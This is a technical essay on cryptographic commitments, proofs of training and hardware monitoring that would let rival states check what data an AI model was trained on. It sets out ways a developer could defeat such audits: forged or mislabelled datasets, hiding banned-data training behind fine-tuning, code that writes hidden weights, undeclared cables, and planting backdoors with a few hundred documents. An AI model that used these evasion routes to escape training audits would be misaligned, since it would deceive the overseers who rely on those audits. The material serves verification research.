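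KZG, which Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg published in 2010, shrinks the commitment to a single group element. It relies on a secret number s. During a setup phase, someone publishes disguised versions of s, s², s³ and so on, from which the prover can compute a disguised version of f(s) for any polynomial f without learning s. This is the commitment. To prove that f(r) = v, the prover uses the fact that f(X) − v is divisible by X − r exactly when the claim is true. It sends a disguised value of the quotient q at s, and the verifier checks that

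f(s) − v = q(s) · (s − r)

using a pairing, an operation that can multiply two disguised numbers once.

With f(X) = X² + 3 and the setup secret s = 10, modulo 97, the commitment hides f(10) = 6. To prove that f(2) = 7, the prover divides X² − 4 by X − 2 and gets the quotient X + 2, which is 12 at s. The check passes because 6 − 7 = −1 and 12 · 8 = 96 are equal modulo 97. A prover that knew s could also pass the check for the false claim that f(2) = 8, by solving 6 − 8 = q · 8 to get q = 24 and sending that in hidden form. Anyone who knows s can therefore open a commitment to any value.

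Large projects create s in a ceremony with many participants, and the secret stays unknown as long as at least one participant destroys their contribution. Two rival states could each contribute, since the verifier needs to trust only its own share. But the verifier would then have one more secret to protect from spies for as long as the treaty lasts.

The original scheme handles polynomials in one variable. PST, a multilinear version from 2013, needs about one group element per variable in the opening proof. For a petabyte, that is 47 elements, or about two kilobytes. Newer schemes such as Mercury and Samaritan, both from 2025, have constant-size proofs.

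Lattice-based schemes multiply the data by a public random matrix and publish the much shorter result. Many datasets give the same result, but a valid opening may contain only small numbers. Two different valid openings of the same result would differ by a list of small numbers that the matrix sends to zero, and finding such a list appears to be hard even for quantum computers. Greyhound (2024) and Jindo (2026) are attempts to make these schemes practical.

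In the table below, n is the number of data words, and the sizes leave out constants and the factor for the security level.

| Family | Binding depends on | Resists known quantum attacks | Setup | Opening proof | Prover's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash-based, one table (Ligero) | collision resistance | yes | none | √n | n log n |
| Hash-based, folding (FRI, BaseFold, WHIR) | collision resistance | yes | none | log² n | n log n |
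| Hash-based, faster codes (Bolt) | collision resistance | yes | none | log n · log log n | n |
| Discrete logarithm (Hyrax) | hardness of discrete logarithms | no | √n public elements | √n | n group operations |
| Pairing-based (KZG, PST, Mercury) | hardness of related problems, and a destroyed secret | no | n elements made from the secret | log n or constant | n group operations |
| Lattice-based (Greyhound) | hardness of finding short vectors | yes | public random matrix | polylogarithmic | about n |

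A hash root remains binding even if the prover later learns to find collisions, but a prover that learns to compute discrete logarithms before the audit can open an old Hyrax or KZG commitment to any values it chooses. A large quantum computer could compute them with Shor's algorithm, which has been public since 1994. Two states that want a commitment to last for decades should therefore choose a hash-based or lattice-based scheme. The folding schemes build new hash trees during each audit, which need a hash function that is secure at that time, but the parties can agree on a newer function for these trees.

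### The cost of committing to a petabyte

The estimates in the next table combine the operation counts for these schemes with the per-core speeds assumed earlier, which were two gigabytes of SHA-256 hashing and 10⁹ field operations per second. For the pairing-based scheme, we assume three group additions per word and three million additions per second. The data words are elements of a field with 2⁶⁴ elements, and the verifier draws its challenges from a larger field. The third column shows how many cores are needed to keep up with a link that delivers the petabyte in 22 hours.

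| Commitment to one petabyte | Estimated work | Cores needed | Memory or storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain hash tree | 140 core-hours | 7 | 64 GB for the tree |
| Bolt | 240 core-hours | 11 | somewhat more than 1 PB for the encoded data |
| Ligero, rows doubled in length | 1,200 core-hours | 56 | 20 GB for the unfinished column hashes |
| BaseFold or WHIR, data doubled in length | 1,900 core-hours | 90 | 2 PB for the encoded data |
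| PST | 35,000 core-hours | 1,600 | 6 PB for the setup file |

These figures could easily be several times too high or too low. They ignore the time needed to move data between disks and memory, which matters most for BaseFold and WHIR because both encode the whole petabyte as one long codeword. A Ligero prover can process the table one row at a time, updating a running hash for each column, so it needs only one pass and modest memory. PST's setup file is six times as large as the dataset because it contains a 48-byte group element for each eight-byte word. Some newer pairing-based schemes, such as Testudo, reduce the file to about √n elements, which would be half a gigabyte.

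The choice of hash function can change the order of the table. According to Bagad and colleagues, hash-based commitments are slower than curve-based ones when the data are small numbers and the hash function is Poseidon, which is designed to need little computation inside proofs but runs slowly on ordinary processors.

The prover must also compute an opening for each audit. With Ligero, it combines the rows of the table twice, and each combination takes about one multiplication per word, or 35 core-hours. A simple BaseFold prover would have to hash about four petabytes of folded data, which takes around 560 core-hours.

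All of these costs, including the 140 core-hours for hashing the dataset, are small for a developer that can run 10²⁵ operations of training. Committing to the computation is more expensive. The intermediate weights that make the GKR circuit shallower would add eight petabytes to the commitment. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proposes that the developer hash six sets of intermediate values per layer at every training step. It estimates that, with optimised code, this hashing would add 0.5% to 1.5% to the cost of training, or up to $1.5 million for a $100 million run. The current code adds 1.6% to 3.3%.

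### Challenges that the prover computes itself

A GKR run over a whole training computation has about a trillion rounds, so both sides have a reason to avoid exchanging messages live. With the Fiat–Shamir transform, the prover computes each challenge by hashing all the messages so far, so it can produce the whole argument alone and anyone can check it later. The transform is provably sound if the hash function behaves like a random function. But a real hash function is a short program that the circuit in the claim can also run.

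For years, the only known failures involved protocols that researchers had designed to fail. In January 2025, *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) showed that a standard argument also fails. The argument combines GKR with a polynomial commitment, and companies had used versions of it. For every hash function, the paper constructs a circuit and an accepted proof of a false statement about that circuit. Roughly, the circuit computes the commitment and the hash function itself, so it can predict a challenge that should be unpredictable.

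The attack also extends to ordinary computations. For any circuit and any output that a cheating prover wants, there is another circuit that computes exactly the same function, but for which the prover can "prove" the false output. Any security guarantee would therefore have to depend on how the circuit is written, and not just on what it computes. This is a problem for training claims because the developer writes the training code, so a rival could review the code, find that it does the right thing, and still accept a false proof. It would be safer for the verifier to produce the circuit from an agreed description of the training procedure.

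Khovratovich and colleagues suggest ensuring that the circuits cannot compute the hash function, either by choosing a deeper hash function or by committing to intermediate values to make the circuits shallower. They leave open whether this is enough. It is also hard to do for training because, as Arnon and Yogev (2025) point out in *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation*, designers keep hash functions simple and fast, while proof systems are meant to handle large and complex circuits.

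Arnon and Yogev propose making the prover solve a puzzle before it can compute a challenge. The puzzle depends on the prover's messages so far, and the challenge is a hash of those messages and the solution. The verifier can check the solution quickly, but a circuit would have to solve the puzzle to predict the challenge. They prove that the method stops this kind of attack in an idealised model. Their construction covers only protocols with three messages, and solving the puzzle must take more work than running the circuit in the claim. For a whole training run, the puzzle would need more than 10²⁵ steps.

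Using a small field can also weaken security. Some provers work in a 32-bit field for speed and repeat the protocol four times to get the security of a 128-bit field. This works if the verifier sends the challenges. Bagad and colleagues warn that with Fiat–Shamir, a prover can attack the rounds one at a time, so the number of repetitions has to grow with the number of rounds. A sum-check with 47 rounds would need 188 repetitions instead of four. At least one project had released code with this flaw.

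Live challenges from the verifier avoid all of these attacks, because no circuit can compute random values that the verifier has not yet generated. Two states already negotiating inspections can probably manage the twelve days of messages that GKR needs, and opening a polynomial commitment adds only about fifty rounds. But a recording of the conversation is not proof to anyone else, since the two parties could have agreed on the challenges beforehand. In a treaty with many members, each state would have to help choose the challenges or trust those that did.

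### How many positions to open

Live challenges do not help if the verifier miscalculates how many positions to open. In a hash-based scheme, the prover may have committed to rows that are not codewords, and the verifier tests only a random combination of them. This test is reliable only if, when the rows are far from the code, the combination is nearly always far from it too. Researchers call this property a proximity gap. *On Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes* (Ben-Sasson, Carmon and colleagues, 2025) explains that, for two rows f and g, if enough of the combinations f + z · g are close to the code, then f and g must both be close to it.

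The number of positions the verifier must open depends on how far the rows can be from the code while this property still holds. Let ρ be the rate of the code, the length of the data divided by the length of the encoding. Goyal and Guruswami (2025), in *Optimal Proximity Gaps for Subspace-Design Codes and (Random) Reed-Solomon Codes*, note that the property holds for errors in up to a fraction 1 − √ρ of the positions, known as the Johnson radius. Many designers instead relied on a conjecture that it holds almost up to 1 − ρ, known as capacity.

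Each opened position misses the errors with probability √ρ at distance 1 − √ρ, and with the lower probability ρ at distance 1 − ρ. With ρ = 1/2, the verifier has to open 256 positions in the first case and 128 in the second to get a soundness error of 2⁻¹²⁸, so the conjecture halved the number of openings. But the proven soundness error with 128 openings is 2⁻⁶⁴, which is much larger than 2⁻¹²⁸, before counting other sources of error.

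In November 2025, Crites and Stewart disproved the strong form of the conjecture in *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures*, along with related conjectures behind WHIR and DEEP-FRI, a variant of FRI. They proposed weaker versions that apply only up to a slightly smaller distance. Ben-Sasson and colleagues, including four of the five people who made the original proximity-gap conjecture, published their own limits the same month. In *Failure of proximity gaps close to capacity*, Krachun, Kazanin and Haböck (2026) then found a simple counterexample for a kind of Reed–Solomon code that deployed systems use. The counterexample is about 1/log n from capacity, where n is the length of the encoding. Ignoring constants, this would be roughly two percentage points for an encoded petabyte.

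These results show that some verifiers open too few positions to provide the advertised security. They don't break a hash function or let a prover change committed data. The counterexamples are close to capacity, so the true security of a scheme that relied on the conjecture is probably between the proven and advertised levels. Writing for the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, Kadianakis (2025) says in *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2* that an advertised 100 bits of security might actually be 80.

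The foundation responded by asking teams that build proof systems for Ethereum to stop relying on the conjectures. Kadianakis set targets of 100 bits of provable security by the end of May 2026 and 128 bits by the end of the year, and introduced a shared tool, soundcalc, that calculates a system's security from the latest proven bounds. In February, Khovratovich, Zapico and Kadianakis moved the 128-bit deadline to early December (*zkEVM Security Sprint*, 2026). The foundation also announced a $1 million prize for settling how far proximity gaps extend. Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi survey the remaining questions in *Open Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement* (2026), and in July they added estimates of what the known attacks would achieve in practice.

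Blockchain designers have a strong incentive to open few positions, because every proof must cross a worldwide network quickly. The foundation's final target allows only 300 kibibytes per proof. A treaty verifier can easily receive a proof of ten megabytes, or even Ligero's six gigabytes. The 300 openings assumed above for a petabyte stay well within the distance for which mathematicians have proved the gap, so two states don't need the conjecture.

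## How proposed systems for verifying training treat the data

Polynomial commitments let a prover finish a GKR proof without showing anyone the data. Research groups have used them and similar tools to build proofs of training. So far these systems either work only for small models or prove claims that leave out most of the training.

### Proving every training step

In a full proof of training, the developer publishes a commitment to the dataset D and another to the model M. It then proves, without revealing D or M to the verifier, that it knows a D and an M that match the commitments and that M = Train(D) for the stated training algorithm.

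Sanjam Garg and colleagues built the first practical protocol of this kind in 2023, for logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares its performance with that of later systems. For a model with 1,000 parameters, the 2023 protocol took about an hour to produce the commitment and ten minutes to produce the proof, which was 350 megabytes.

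Kaizen, from 2024, handles neural networks. It proves each training iteration with a GKR-style protocol and combines these proofs into one smaller than two megabytes, however long the training ran. But on VGG-11, an image classifier with ten million parameters, the prover needs about 15 minutes per iteration. At that speed, a million iterations would take 28 years, and a trillion-parameter model is 100,000 times larger than VGG-11.

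One way to reduce the work is to prove only fine-tuning, in which a developer adapts an existing model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) does this for LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights alone. The developer uses hash trees to commit to its data sources, their licences, the preprocessing and a quota for each source. It then proves that it drew its batches from the committed data, kept to the quotas and computed every update correctly. The paper reports 17 to 31 seconds of proving per step, so a thousand steps would take less than nine hours. These figures deserve some caution, because the paper's introduction and literature review include unrelated material on Wi-Fi sensing and keystroke eavesdropping. The proof also starts from a public model, so it does not cover the data that trained that model.

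*ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) verifies the training of XGBoost models, which combine many decision trees and are widely used for tables of financial or medical records. The protocol follows each data point through the finished trees and checks that every split was the best one for the points that reached it. Because it does not repeat the training, the prover can work on all the trees in parallel. Melissaris and colleagues tested it on three datasets, including one on breast cancer and one on credit defaults. They replaced floating-point arithmetic with fixed-point numbers, which changed the accuracy by less than 1%.

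They also warn that in a proof of training over a finite field, a prover could cheat by pushing a total past the modulus to make a large number look small. Modulo 97, for example, 60 + 50 is 13. Any such proof therefore has to check that intermediate values stay within range. Melissaris and colleagues found soundness gaps in earlier proofs of training and inference.

### Showing the verifier the data

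A verifier who may read everything and repeat parts of the run does not need proofs. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023), the developer gives the verifier its data, its code and the checkpoints (copies of the weights) saved during training. The verifier reruns a few segments between checkpoints and compares the results. Choi and colleagues assume that the verifier keeps all this material secure.

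Rerunning many segments would take too much compute, so the proposed system adds a test that is light enough to run on all of them. Language models briefly memorise the text they have just been trained on. If a developer trained on a segment, the model's predictions for that segment should improve more than its predictions for unseen text. The verifier measures the improvement on some unseen texts and finds the level that the lowest 10% fall below. If only 2% of the segment's texts fall below that level, the developer skipped at most about a fifth of the segment, because 2% is a fifth of 10%.

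The method adds as little as 1.3% to the computation, and the memorisation effect appeared in language models with up to a billion parameters. But Choi and colleagues do not claim that the method is provably robust. They also say that a verifier using so little computation will almost certainly miss a change to a few data points, and a few hundred documents can be enough to plant a backdoor.

Even a verifier that can see everything needs a computational assumption if it checks the training only after it has ended. Other datasets that would produce the same weights almost certainly exist, so Choi and colleagues require only that a developer cannot feasibly find one. The easiest attack is to claim that training started from the final weights, which would be consistent with any dataset. To prevent this, the developer has to commit in advance to the random seed that sets the starting weights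 and the order of the data.

### Leaving training out of the claim

Some newer systems prove a property of the finished model instead of proving every training iteration. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025), for example, prove that the model is close to the best fit for the committed data. This approach is much better suited to logistic regression, which can have a single best fit, than to large neural networks.

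In *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025), an authority such as a hospital signs a description of its dataset. The developer then proves that an answer came from a model bound to that dataset, without revealing the dataset or the weights. Proving takes less than a second because the proof skips the training steps. *ZKPROV* instead offers a statistical guarantee that the model could not have reached its state without exposure to the data. Even if that guarantee holds, the developer could also have trained on other data.

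Liang and colleagues leave the training data out of the claim being proved. The developer first commits to the finished weights. An auditor then picks some text, and the developer proves the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts that text. Because the weights are already fixed, the developer cannot tune them to the text.

The proof covers one pass of the text through the model, so the computation it needs does not depend on how long the model was trained. For a model with 13 billion parameters and a text of 512 tokens, it takes an estimated 131 seconds on an A100 graphics chip. The estimate comes from adding up benchmarks of the main operations on synthetic numbers, not from timing a complete proof for a real model. Committing to the weights takes about another half hour, once per model.

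The soundness bound of this system has two parts. The errors from sum-check, and from the lookup tables that replace functions such as exponentials, total less than 2⁻²⁰⁹ against any prover. The commitments and their openings add an error of about 2⁻¹²⁷, and that bound holds only if discrete logarithms are hard to compute. The auditor needs the commitment for the weights because it cannot read them, but it has the test text and can do the final input check on that directly.

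A model's loss is indirect evidence about its training data. An unusually low loss on a document suggests that the model memorised it. Liang and colleagues cite experiments in which further training on biomedical text lowered the loss on unseen biomedical text from 1.32 to 0.99, so an auditor might notice that a developer had trained on a large banned collection. But a normal loss does not show that a particular document was absent from the training data.

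In *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026) certify how stable a model's loss on the committed data is when its weights change slightly, but they do not prove how the model was trained. This stability indicates how well the model will handle new data. For VGG-11, the proof takes 89 minutes. They estimate that proving the whole training run, with 150 passes over the data, would take 118,671 hours, or more than 13 years.

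| System | What the developer commits to or hands over | Who else sees the data | What the verifier learns | Tested on | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | dataset and model | nobody | the model results from the stated training | 1,000 parameters | binding commitments |
| Kaizen | dataset and model | nobody | the model results from the stated training | 10 million parameters | binding polynomial commitments |
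| Choi and colleagues | data, code and checkpoints, handed over | the verifier | most of the declared data went into the run | up to 1 billion parameters | no undiscovered way to fake a run |
| Akgül and colleagues | sources, licences and quotas | nobody | fine-tuning followed the declared recipe | LoRA fine-tuning | binding hash trees, honest labels |
| Namazi and colleagues | signed dataset and weights | the authority that signs | the model was exposed to the signed data | fine-tuned language models | pairing-based cryptography, an honest signer |
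| Melissaris and colleagues | dataset and trees | nobody | the trees result from the stated training | three tabular datasets | binding commitments |
| Liang and colleagues | weights only | nobody | the loss on text the auditor chose | 13 billion parameters, main operations only | hard discrete logarithms |
| Tan and colleagues | dataset and model | nobody | the model's loss is stable | 10 million parameters | an authenticated dataset |

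### Data that are unchanged but false or incomplete

Tan and colleagues assume that the developer cannot make up, replace or modify the dataset it uses for the certificate, and they exclude forged datasets from their threat model. They note that earlier work on proofs of training makes the same assumption.

A commitment cannot justify this assumption. It shows that the proof uses the data the developer committed to, but a developer can commit to a forged dataset as easily as to a real one.

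The scheme of Akgül and colleagues does not detect false labels. Its quota for news articles applies to whatever the developer has labelled as news. If the developer files banned documents under that label, the hash tree is still correct and the proof still passes verification.

The declared data may also be incomplete. Suppose a developer trains a model on banned data, declares the resulting weights as its starting point, and fine-tunes them on clean text. It can give a valid proof that accounts for every document used in the fine-tuning, although the model still contains what it learned from the banned data. A proof that covers training from random weights onward rules this out, but the developer could instead have the first model write a large body of text and train a second model on it from scratch. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers produce the program that generated any synthetic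 data, and note that this program may itself need an audit. If the program is a language model, the audit would have to cover that model's training data.

Signatures help show where data came from. A newspaper could publish a commitment to its archive, and the developer could prove that each article it used belongs to that archive. For web pages, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues describe tools called oracles in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), which can show that a program fetched its data from a particular site. They stress that an oracle cannot show that the data are correct. If a weather site reports rain on a dry day, the proof of origin is still valid.

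Between rival states, a signature from a publisher in the prover's own country gives the other side little assurance, since the government could have ordered it. Baker and colleagues propose tracing a random sample of the data to a large public dataset, to an outside supplier or to the program that generated it. A rival could then look up the sampled web pages in its own copy of a public crawl. Even public data can carry a planted message, so Baker and colleagues suggest accepting only datasets old enough that nobody could have prepared them for the violation. A developer that followed this rule could not train on recent text.

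### Designs for states

Baker and colleagues focus most of their technical work on hardware. In one of their designs, the AI chips sign certificates recording which code and data produced a model. These certificates contain digests, but the verifier mainly has to trust that the chip's owner cannot extract the chip's signing key or change its software. Such chips have a discouraging security record. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification.

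A chip alone cannot identify which of its inputs are the training data. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer could encode the real data in harmless-looking inputs or generate the data inside the cluster. To find the data, the system software would have to analyse the code and the contents of memory.

Another design uses a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both states secure. The verifier supplies the machines and guards their integrity. The prover controls the room around them and limits what leaves it, ideally to a verdict of a few bits. The verifier's software can then read the whole dataset without its inspectors reading any of it. The cluster can also repeat random segments of training, as Choi and colleagues proposed, but without their assumption that the verifier will keep the data secure.

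Repeating segments does not help if the cheating is written into the declared code. Baker and colleagues describe "training" code that ignores the learning algorithm and overwrites the weights with values hidden in the data. Even a trillion weights would take up only 0.2% of a petabyte. A GKR proof of this run would also be valid, because the declared code does turn the declared data into the declared weights. Baker and colleagues suggest that the developer split its code into a loss function, a gradient calculation and a simple update rule, which the verifier runs separately. The update rule might have to fit in 10,000 characters of Python.

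*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar design. Each data centre gets narrow-purpose verification hardware, and a separate data centre that both states have verified runs computations on the confidential material. The paper assumes that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors would have to cover those sites too.

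Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today, but could after five years of serious effort. According to Baker and colleagues, engineers still have to design or identify suitable monitoring devices and tamper-proof enclosures for servers, and states have to build the trusted clusters. Baker and colleagues expect that, until then, a determined state could get around the hardware-based checks. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start sooner, but they depend on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal those employees are.

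### Hashing network traffic and recomputing samples

A network tap reads the data passing between chips or servers, which gives the verifier a training record that the developer did not write. A tap on a server's connection might read 100 gigabytes per second, enough to fill a one-terabyte disk every ten seconds, so Baker and colleagues suggest logging only random samples.

Proposals from 2026 have the device hash the traffic as it passes. In outline, the check works as follows:

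1. During training, the device divides the traffic into short intervals and records a hash of each one.
2. After training, the verifier picks some intervals at random.
3. The developer brings the weights, the data and the code for those intervals to a jointly trusted facility.
4. The facility repeats the computation, hashes the traffic that this produces and compares the hashes.

The hashes take up almost no space, but they require exact reproduction because one different bit changes the whole hash. At 100 gigabytes per second, about 500 petabytes would pass a single tap in a sixty-day run. The developer could hardly store that much for every server, so it would have to regenerate the traffic from saved checkpoints. To match the hashes, it would need routines that add numbers in a fixed order, like those for DeepSeek-V4.

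If the developer slipped 250 undeclared documents into 250 of a million training steps, the facility would need to recompute about 12,000 steps, or 1.2% of the run, for a 95% chance of including at least one affected step. For the larger DeepSeek-V4 model, this recomputation would take about 10²³ operations, so the trusted cluster would have to be substantial. Recomputing 300 steps would give the same chance of catching a developer that used undeclared data in 1% of its steps.

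This check depends on physical custody at two points. The inspectors must know that the tap is intact and that no data reach the chips by another route, and both states must trust the facility. If the hash function is public, the check also depends on collisions being hard to find, because a developer that can find them could prepare two versions of the same stretch of data with the same hash.

The device could avoid this last assumption by computing a fingerprint of each interval with a secret random key instead of a public hash. The trusted facility would hold the same key and report only whether the values match, so the developer would learn very little about the key from an audit. The traffic record would then be unconditionally sound, as long as the device keeps its key secret while sitting in the developer's own building. At the speeds assumed earlier, a tap at 100 gigabytes per second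 needs about 13 cores for fingerprints and 50 for SHA-256. If the developer does the hashing itself, as Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose, the verifier has to rely on a digest.

For a record of traffic to be useful, the verifier must also be able to work out from it that the cluster ran only the declared code, which Baker and colleagues call "an unsolved problem". Recomputing the declared work helps, but a tap outside a server cannot record what happens inside it.

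### Choosing a method for one petabyte

Suppose a treaty bans training on 10,000 listed documents. A state is about to train a model on one petabyte of data for sixty days, and its rival wants to check that the data contain none of these documents. The treaty also lets the rival add documents to the list for the next ten years. The rival can accept a digest that the developer publishes before training, or insist on a machine that reads the data as they pass through the cable between the storage and the chips.

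The reading machine needs no cryptography to check the data against the original list. As the data pass through, it can look for runs of words shared with the 10,000 documents, as Vollmer did with test questions, and output a single bit. If the verifier has only a digest, the developer has to prove that each passage is absent, which would take about 15,000 core-years per passage with the 2011 implementation.

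Documents that the rival adds later need a proof under either arrangement, and producing it takes the prover about the same amount of work. The arrangements differ in what links the proof to the data.

| | Digest from the developer | Fingerprints taken on site |
|---|---|---|
| Work before or during training | 1,200 core-hours for a Ligero commitment | 35,000 core-hours for 1,000 fingerprints, or 24 cores for sixty days |
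| What leaves the building | 32 bytes | 16 kilobytes |
| Number of later audits | unlimited | 1,000 |
| Who can check | anyone | only the holder of the secret points |
| How a developer could swap the data later | find a collision before publishing | steal a secret point |
| Link to the data the chips used | only through a proof of the whole training run | the machine's position on the only cable |

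The final row should matter most, because a developer can publish the digest of a clean dataset and train on another without attacking SHA-256. Only a proof of the whole training run would expose the substitution, and no existing system comes near the 10²⁵ operations it would have to cover. The digest alone therefore supports only the weaker claim that the developer holds a dataset without the listed documents. If the state admits the machine, its rival should choose the fingerprints.

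It can also have both the fingerprints and the Ligero commitment. The machine can compute the commitment in the same pass, using less than one additional core over the sixty days, and every later audit can test the developer's answer against the commitment and a fingerprint. To swap the data, the developer would then need both a stolen point and a collision it had prepared before training. The commitment would also still work after the rival had used up its thousand fingerprints. Neither check would detect a second cable, so the inspectors should spend most of their time on the wiring.
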